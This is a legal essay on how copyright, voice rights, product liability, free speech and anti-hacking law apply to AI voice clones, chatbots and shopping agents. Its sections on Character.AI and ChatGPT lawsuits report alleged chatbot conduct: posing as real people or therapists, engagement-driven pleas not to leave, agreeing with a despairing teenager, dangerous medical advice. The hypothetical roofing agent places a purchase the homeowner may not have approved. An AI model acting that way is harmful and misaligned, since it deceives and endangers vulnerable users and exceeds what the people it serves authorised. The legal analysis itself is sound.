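Congress wrote the first version of this rule in 1971, when it gave sound recordings federal copyright for the first time. Cheap tape copying was hurting record companies. The House Judiciary Committee's *Prohibiting Piracy of Sound Recordings* (1971) describes the aim as a limited copyright against "unauthorized duplication and piracy". Congress did not want a singer to own a style by being the first to record a song in it.

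In 1974 a federal judge in California considered the case of people who had copied hit records onto tape with small changes that listeners were not supposed to notice. The *Memorandum Opinion re Jury Instructions* treats the altered copies as infringing because the law covers duplicates that "directly or indirectly" recapture the original sounds, which an independent imitation does not do.

AI music is hard to classify as either a copy of a recording or a new performance that imitates it. A generator computes every sound afresh, so its provider can argue that each track is an independent fixation. The record company can answer that the sounds are not independent if the model learned them from the recording. For music in the style of a band, the provider has the better argument, because section 114(b) allows deliberate imitation and human imitators also learn by listening to records. If the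 model has memorised a track and returns a nearly identical performance, with the same breaths and the same slightly late drumbeat, it has indirectly recaptured the original. Software also rebuilds the sound from an MP3 file, so rebuilding it does not make the result an imitation.

GEMA did not face this problem in its case against Suno, because it sued over the compositions and not the recordings. In the United States, a songwriter may likewise have a stronger claim than the singer whose performance made the song famous.

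Section 114(b) also had an unwritten practical limit in 1971. Imitating a famous singer required a talented impressionist, a studio and some money, so few people did it. A voice model can produce thousands of imitations in an afternoon. The section's wording still covers these imitations, but Congress was weighing a much smaller threat to singers' income.

### The voice as something to own

Copyright gives even less help to the actor whose voice the roofing firm's agent resembles. He owns no copyright in how he sounds. The Ninth Circuit gave the reason in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988): "A voice is not copyrightable. The sounds are not 'fixed.'" If the voice model learned from his films, somebody may have copied them, but a studio usually owns the copyright in those films.

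Bette Midler won a lawsuit over an imitation of her voice. After she refused to sing in a car commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California. The claim protects a person's identity rather than a work, so it applies even though every sound in the commercial was new, but it does little for people who are not famous.

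Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors, known to their clients but not to the public. They sold recordings to buyers who contacted them through Fiverr, a website for freelancers, and allegedly promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. According to the actors' complaint, the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, and Lovo cloned both actors' voices and offered the clones to its customers under invented names. Lehrman learned of his clone when he heard it on a podcast.

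In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (July 2025), Judge Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed some of the actors' claims. The copyright claim over the clones' speech failed because section 114(b) permits new sounds that imitate a recording. The claim about training failed because the actors had not adequately explained how it infringed their recordings. He also dismissed claims under federal trademark law because customers were buying the voices as a product and did not take them as a sign of its source.

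The copyright claim over Lovo's alleged use of Sage's actual recordings in its promotional material survived. So did claims for breach of contract, deceptive business practices, and violation of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Judge Oetken read "voice" in that law as covering a digital clone. The actors kept their case mostly because New York's legislature had protected the voice itself and because they had dealt with Lovo directly. A person whose voice a company takes from a podcast would have no contract to enforce.

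Tennessee, the home of much of the country's music industry, went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether actual or simulated. This reverses the outcome under section 114(b), since the owner no longer has to show that anyone reused a recording. The Act covers people who make someone's voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. It also covers companies that distribute software whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission.

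The NO FAKES bill, which senators of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. It covers a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance. The bill would not cover a human impressionist, but the Tennessee law might, because it uses the word "simulation" without specifying a machine. The bill includes transmitted replicas, so it could apply to an unrecorded live phone call. It would also require online services to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint, and it has exceptions for uses such as news reporting and parody.

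A right in the voice applies to the roofing firm if the firm asked for a clone of the actor. The claim is weaker if an employee picked a stock voice from a menu without recognising it, because the Tennessee law requires knowledge. The provider of the voice knows or can find out where it came from, but a general speech generator has many lawful uses, so unauthorised cloning is probably not its primary purpose. If the actor wrote to both companies, neither could easily claim ignorance afterwards.

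A resemblance also does not prove that anyone made a clone. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded it in her own natural voice. If that is right, a rule based only on what listeners hear could stop the second actress from selling her own voice. Under a better rule, courts would consider where the voice came from and whether anyone meant to evoke a particular person, as the court did in Midler's case. The provider's records of its recordings and instructions could establish both.

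Services that host cloned voices uploaded by users face uncertainty under Section 230, because courts disagree on whether its exception for intellectual property law covers state rights of this kind. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception as covering only federal law, while the Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it can cover a state right over a person's likeness. The same upload could therefore expose a platform to a claim in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles. The NO FAKES bill would settle the question for the right it proposes by classifying that right as intellectual property.

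All of these rights belong to the person imitated, so the homeowner who trusted the call because she recognised the actor's voice has no claim under them. If the actor had licensed his voice to the roofing firm, the call would have been lawful under both the Tennessee law and the bill. Her protection comes from the rules on consent to artificial voices and from laws against deception.

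## "Speech" or "product": harm to the person using the system

Suppose the roofing firm's agent tells the homeowner that her skylight will bear her weight, and she steps on it and falls. Defamation law, copyright and the consent rule for calls do not cover this harm. She needs a law that protects people who believe what the system tells them.

Injured users and their families have mostly sued under product liability law, arguing that a chatbot is a defective product. Providers answer that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Most of the leading cases concern people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months, several of whom died by suicide.

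### What makes a product defective

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In most US states, an injured person can sue under strict liability, without proving carelessness. A design defect makes every unit of a product unreasonably dangerous, as when a heater tips over too easily. To identify one, some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others whether a feasible alternative design would have reduced the danger at reasonable cost. A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a danger that users would not notice.

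A cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's design. But a chatbot's dangerous answers come from the same weights and settings as its good ones, so if one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, that rate is a feature of the design. A plaintiff would have to show that another design would have lowered that rate without making the chatbot much less useful.

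Strict liability usually covers injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. A homeowner who pays for unnecessary roof repairs because the agent misled her would have to rely on contract law or the law of misrepresentation.

### The mushroom book

The two plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

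The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that the physical book is a product but the ideas in it are not, so strict liability did not apply to the misleading descriptions. The judges worried that people would hesitate to share ideas if they had to pay for every error, however careful they had been. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes, so the negligence claim also failed.

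Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, so the Ninth Circuit had to explain why the mushroom guide was different. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool for finding one's way, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

A chatbot can resemble either the compass or the book. Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat is using the chatbot as an instrument, while an essay it writes on mushrooms in folklore is much more like a book. The court's worry about discouraging authors applies only partly to chatbots. A provider can test its system on thousands of photographs before release and correct it afterwards, which no author can do with a printed book. But a provider facing strict liability might block all questions about mushrooms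 and medicines, and many people would lose useful answers.

Two suits against OpenAI raise this problem. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, also from Law360, reports a plaintiff's allegation that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could compare both answers to the mushroom book, but the comparison is weaker for the drug schedule, which was made for one patient and so is closer to a prescription than to a general guide.

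### Whose freedom of speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government, including courts that award damages under state law, so it can defeat a product liability claim if a chatbot's output is protected speech. The defence requires someone who holds the right, which could be the provider or the user who receives the output, but not the chatbot. A federal judge in Florida made this point about chatbots in 2025, citing a 1983 case in which the court said that a talking cat was not a person protected by the Bill of Rights.

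Providers rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and that the player's participation does not remove First Amendment protection. A provider can argue that a chatbot playing a character also communicates ideas in this way, but writers scripted the games' dialogue, unlike the chatbot's.

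*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. She did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if a platform's owners had an AI tool decide which posts were "hateful" and remove them. She doubted that a human would have made an expressive choice in that case. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, noted that developers do not fully understand why their models decide as they do, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

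These opinions do not settle the status of a chatbot's conversation. Both justices only raised questions, and they were thinking of software that sorts other people's posts.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

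Her complaint described an app that seemed designed to blur the difference between a person and a program. Characters typed "Uhm", and an ellipsis appeared before a reply arrived. Many characters insisted they were real people, and some called themselves therapists. Until mid-2024 the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI, a think tank, its two main points were that courts have long dismissed suits that blame films, games and songs for a suicide or a killing, and that users have their own right to receive what the chatbots produce. Nolan (2025) reports in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that the company did not rely on Section 230.

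In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go forward. She first held that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. Conway found that it had relied on analogies to games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited Justice Barrett's doubts and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. Her ruling left the question open, and the company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

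On the product question, Judge Conway distinguished the app from the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case alleging that Lyft's app had distracted a driver and caused a crash, where the app was a product because the claim did not depend on any idea it expressed. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also about defects in the app itself: the lack of age checks or any way to report problems, the human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself.

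She also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. For the warning claim, it was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology for the model and helped to integrate it, as the maker of a component might. This matters for the reach test because the company that supplies the underlying model may be able to prevent more harm than the company whose name is on the app.

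Judge Conway's speech ruling has a gap. She accepted that the company could rely on listeners' rights, but then applied Justice Barrett's question of whether a *speaker* has made an expressive choice. If listeners have a right of their own, the absence of a human speaker may not matter.

FIRE, a free speech group, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and urged an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one encourage more suits, which could eventually extinguish the AI industry. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly than its text allows, describing Judge Conway as reaching the question of whether the language model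 itself is a defective product. She had decided only that parts of the complaint described a product, and had not found any defect.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Judge Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement covered several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability.

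### Two accounts of AI output and the First Amendment

Scholars had already disagreed about the question Judge Conway left open. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment should generally protect what models produce. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues the opposite. Both papers accept that a model has no constitutional rights, so they disagree about the rights of the people who make and use it.

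Volokh and his co-authors think a model's output may sometimes be the provider's speech, because the company trains and adjusts the model to answer in certain ways. Salib replies that a provider builds a system that can produce almost any message and does not mean to communicate any particular one. Each is right about some outputs. If a company instructs its model not to endorse political candidates, the refusal reflects the company's choice. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the affectionate messages that Sewell Setzer received, although the company chose to build characters that write such messages.

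The argument relies more on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad, even though a foreign government has no First Amendment rights. Volokh and his co-authors infer that people can also have a right to receive a model's output. Salib thinks a right to listen depends on somebody communicating. The foreign mail had human authors who meant something by it, but a generated reply has no such author.

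The consequences favour some protection for listeners, though *Lamont* does not settle the matter. Suppose a state made it unlawful for chatbots to criticise the governor. Voters would lose information and argument even if no person had composed the banned sentences. Barthold (2026) argues similarly in *AI and the First Amendment* that output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government decide which answers people may get. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC took a middle position at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026). She saw government control of viewpoints as the central danger, but said that only some of what developers do is expressive.

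Users can also be speakers, as when someone uses a model to draft a letter to a newspaper. Salib accepts that restricting a tool can burden people who use it to speak, but he thinks courts should review such laws less strictly than direct bans on speech. He is mainly concerned with safety laws, such as a rule against models giving instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. If every output had full protection, the government would have to show that a rule aimed at particular content served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Volokh and his co-authors would answer that existing exceptions to that protection, such as the one for libel, also apply to generated words.

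A listener's right is an awkward defence when the listener is the person who was harmed. Garcia sued on behalf of her son, and the company invoked the rights of users like him in its defence. The argument makes more sense for the app's other users, because Garcia also sought a court order that would have changed the service for them. It is weaker against a claim for damages alone, although a large enough award would also push the company to change the app.

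### The ChatGPT cases

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of the suits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, bring four product liability claims among those in their *First Amended Complaint*. They allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims give them a second route if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI says it is not, and describes it as a "software based service" (quoted in National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026).

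OpenAI also disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The referrals could help OpenAI as evidence that the system directed him to help, but they could also help the other side as evidence that it detected the danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued.

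In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with eleven other suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI supported the step and the Raines opposed it. The order put all twelve suits on hold until a coordinating judge took over. It also barred argument in the meantime over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The families' petition lists the alleged defects as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to agree with whatever users feel and to prolong conversations. It also cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At that scale, a design that endangered one user in a million each week would endanger 700 people a week.

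No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech. The one notable ruling elsewhere is procedural. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who decided the Meta advertising cases, refused to pause or dismiss a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after allegedly delusional conversations with ChatGPT. Seeborg doubted that a related state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News.

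Tech Justice Law announced three new suits on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Other suits concern victims who never used the chatbot. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has also sued, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that complaint to serve as a model for other plaintiffs. Legislatures may answer some of these questions first. A Senate bill would apply product liability law to AI systems (Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate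 Over Online Speech*).

### Design and words in a companion chatbot

Judge Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas is easy to apply to Lyft, whose app could distract a driver whatever words were on the screen. It is much harder to apply to a companion chatbot, such as one that a distressed 15-year-old uses late at night.

| What happens | Why it looks like design | Why it looks like speech |
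|---|---|---|
| He signs up with no age check | It happens before any conversation | It hardly does |
| The app sends him a message at 2 a.m. | The company set the timer | The message says something |
| The chatbot brings up a secret he shared last month | The company can switch the memory off | Recalling a secret is part of a conversation |
| He types that he should sleep, and it replies "Please don't leave me" | Training favoured replies that keep users talking | A novelist could write the same line |
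| It agrees that his life will never improve | Training favoured agreement | The harm comes from the idea |

The last two rows cause the difficulty. Companies adjust a model by scoring its replies and changing the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the score rises when users stay longer, the model can learn to produce pleas to stay that nobody wrote. Because the design produces the words, each side can argue that its category covers the whole case. Garcia's lawyers could attribute every harmful sentence to the design, and Judge Conway came close to accepting this when she wrote that the harmful interactions were possible only because of the alleged defects. A provider can reply that any change to the training changes what the chatbot expresses.

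It would be better to ask what the plaintiff thinks the company should have done differently. A claim should count as one about design if the company could have made the change without a court deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. Leaving conversation length out of the training score would meet this condition, and so would an age check. A demand that the chatbot never discuss despair would not, because it would also rule out a frank conversation about a poem or a bereavement. The company's training records and experiments would show whether it had rewarded long conversations and what happened when it stopped.

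Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the alternative design was safer. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever a user sounds hopeless might leave that user alone at the worst moment. Proving which design is safer would take evidence about people in crisis, and the answer may differ between teenagers and adults. Courts have some practice with similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports a ruling that juries would decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people.

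The provider could still lose even if a court treated the chatbot's words as speech. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter and rejected her free speech defence. She had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with suicide. The decision depended on her having pressured a vulnerable person at the decisive moment, and most conversations in these suits would probably not meet that demanding standard. But a provider can hardly claim more protection for generated words than Carter had for her own.

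### Europe: software, but not information

The EU has answered part of the product question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, defines software as a product. Its preamble lists AI systems as examples, whether people install them or use them online, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would fail there. Claimants don't have to prove fault, and they can recover compensation for medically recognised harm to psychological health, which is relevant to claims about companion chatbots. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

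The preamble also excludes information, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar line under the old directive in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

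A chatbot's answer seems to fit both categories, because it is information that software generates. Providers will compare it to the horseradish column or an e-book. Their argument is strongest when the answer accurately summarises a mistaken source, because the error is in the information.

Claimants can answer with the Court's own reasoning in *Krone*. Advice was not an inherent characteristic of a printed newspaper, which would have been the same physical object with different words in it, whereas a chatbot's function is to produce answers. The preamble's examples also describe files whose content somebody has already fixed, but a chatbot's answer has no fixed content until the chatbot generates it. A dosage calculator that displays the wrong number is surely defective software, even though the number is information, and a chatbot that computes the same wrong dose should also count as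 defective, even if it puts the number in a sentence.

The claimants have the better argument when the software exists to provide the answer that someone used, such as a dose or a mushroom identification. Their argument weakens as the output more closely resembles a work that people read for its ideas. A generated novel that distresses a reader should count as information, for the same reason a printed one does. The companion chatbot again falls between the two, though a claim about its memory or training would concern the software even if a court classed its sentences as information. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions.

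In the EU, the homeowner who fell through the skylight could claim against the maker of the AI system if the court treated the advice as a malfunction. The directive also treats a company that puts its own name on a product as the manufacturer. A roofing firm that presents the agent to customers as its own might therefore be liable for a model it cannot retrain.

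## "Person" and "access": systems that act

At the end of the roofing call, the AI agent orders materials through the homeowner's account on a shop's website. The order contains no falsehood and copies no one's work, but it costs the homeowner money she may never have agreed to spend. Defamation and copyright law cannot help her, because they deal with what an output contains and her complaint is about what the agent did.

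### From output to act

A model's output becomes an act when someone connects the model to software that carries it out. If a model writes "order 40 bundles of shingles" in a chat window, the homeowner can read the words and ignore them. If the firm has connected the model to a web browser, the same words can place the order without anyone reading or believing them first.

Much of the law on content relies on a reader, who is missing when a system acts. An accusation harms someone through the people who hear it, so a judge can ask what a reasonable listener would have understood. A warning that the system makes mistakes may lead a reader to doubt an accusation, but it does not cancel a purchase the system has made. A login has hardly any content to examine. An email that an agent sends in someone's name may be entirely accurate and still do harm, because the person never chose to send it.

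Laws about acts depend on who did something, whether that person had permission and, often, whether they meant to do it. The consent rule for AI callers is partly such a law, which is why Jacob Howard could lose his case over the verbs "make" and "initiate". For agents that use websites, the most contested American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute.

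In 1996 Congress extended the CFAA to any "protected computer", which covers nearly every machine on the internet. A company suing under the provision used against AI agents must show that the defendant intentionally accessed such a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. The company must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Violating the same prohibition is a crime. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, and it does not define "access".

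### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a purchase this way. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction about what to do on the page. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the cycle repeats. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so every request Amazon receives comes from the user's computer.

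Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Browsers send websites a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software making the request. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human shopper, and Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling.

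On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power's service brought a person's social media accounts together in one place, and Facebook users had given it permission to use theirs. The Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook had told Power to stop, Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'.

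Judge Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) identified the main weakness of her ruling, which is that it allowed a website's terms of service to override a customer's decision to let an agent use the customer's own account. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

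### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one appeals judge at the June hearing worried about "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to a new technology. The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August.

Judge Milan Smith found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers, then considered whether it used the Assistant to get in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Judge Smith reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In his view, the user enters Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not gain entry merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

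He cited a dictionary and a definition from the federal firearms statute for the meaning of "whoever". The CFAA's own definition of "person", which covers individuals, companies and any "legal or other entity", would have produced the same result, because software is none of these.

*Power Ventures* was not a direct precedent against his reading, because the judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had argued about permission. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, also supported him. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its customers could be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime, and Judge Smith doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who use a shopping assistant.

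Amazon also sued under a California statute that defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. The court held that this claim failed too, because the statute still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Perplexity's servers supply the instructions for each click, and each click sends input to Amazon, so Amazon had a reasonable argument that Perplexity caused that input.

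Amazon also lost on the other conditions for an injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had complained that the Assistant might give customers a worse shopping experience, but the judges expected customers who had chosen to use the Assistant to blame it, not Amazon.

Judge Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. He left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the judges also did not reach the question of authorisation. *Power Ventures* therefore still governs a company that does "access" a site after receiving a warning.

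On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had used the wrong standard to review Judge Chesney's decision, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 10 September. The suit continues before the trial court, where Amazon could present new evidence about how much control Perplexity has.

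### A tool, but whose?

The tool view keeps a person legally responsible. If the law treated the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, the responsible party would have no money and no reason to fear a judgment. The tool view also protects uses that have little to do with shopping. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls the ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. EFF, whose description of the system the court adopted, says large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make helpful tools for users.

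Even if the Assistant is a tool, most of the dispute is about whose tool it was. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Safari inserts an address that the customer has already stored, but a customer who asks for "the best printer paper under $20" leaves the choice of paper to Perplexity's servers.

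The ruling that cable customers made their own recordings supports Perplexity only in part, because the customers had picked the programmes. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, compares the Amazon case to Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He wonders whether Ticketmaster could now sue only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win on some other legal theory.

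Amazon objects more broadly in its petition that website owners have lost the ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). A site needs to be able to refuse software that could damage it. But Amazon itself operates an agent, "Buy for Me", that makes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, uses that example to argue against letting any site create federal liability merely by objecting to an agent. Amazon also has other remedies, such as closing the accounts of customers who break its terms. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but it later won its contract claim and obtained a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

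The ruling's drawback is that it shifts legal risk to users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, which welcomes the decision, warns that a company trying to keep agents out now knows to pursue their users. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make users criminals, but a company could still bring a civil claim against them for breaching its site's terms. A threatening letter may be enough to make a customer give up.

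Wu's main criticism is that the outcome depended on where the software was running. Comet works through the user's browser, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer. A customer could give both the same instruction and get the same paper, but only OpenAI would contact the shop directly. Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the user's permission should cover the provider, unless the website's operator shows that the provider used the session for its own purposes.

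Wu's test fits the roofing firm's agent, which may well run on the provider's servers. The test resembles an approach to password sharing that the law professor Orin Kerr has advocated since 2016. Kerr explains in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) that a person who borrows someone's login is authorised only while acting as that person's agent, much as an employee might hold a key to the boss's house to feed the pets. If the homeowner agreed to an order for her own roof, the roofing firm may use her account to place it. If the agent adds shingles for another customer's job, the firm is no longer acting on her behalf, even though the password and software are the same.

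### Older rules for machines that make deals

American contract law has dealt with automated buyers and sellers for a quarter of a century. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of the deal. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent was involved, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

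Under these statutes, a machine's deal can be a contract, but that last condition leaves open who is bound by it. The drafters had in mind software that followed preset rules, such as a program that reorders stock when a shelf is empty. The state law also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Someone who types 100 instead of 10, for example, can cancel if the system gave no chance to correct the error. The law does not give the same right to a person whose *own* agent ordered 100.

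In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the idea that software could be legally responsible for its own actions. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, so he bought one at full price. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal found that the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called a "remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

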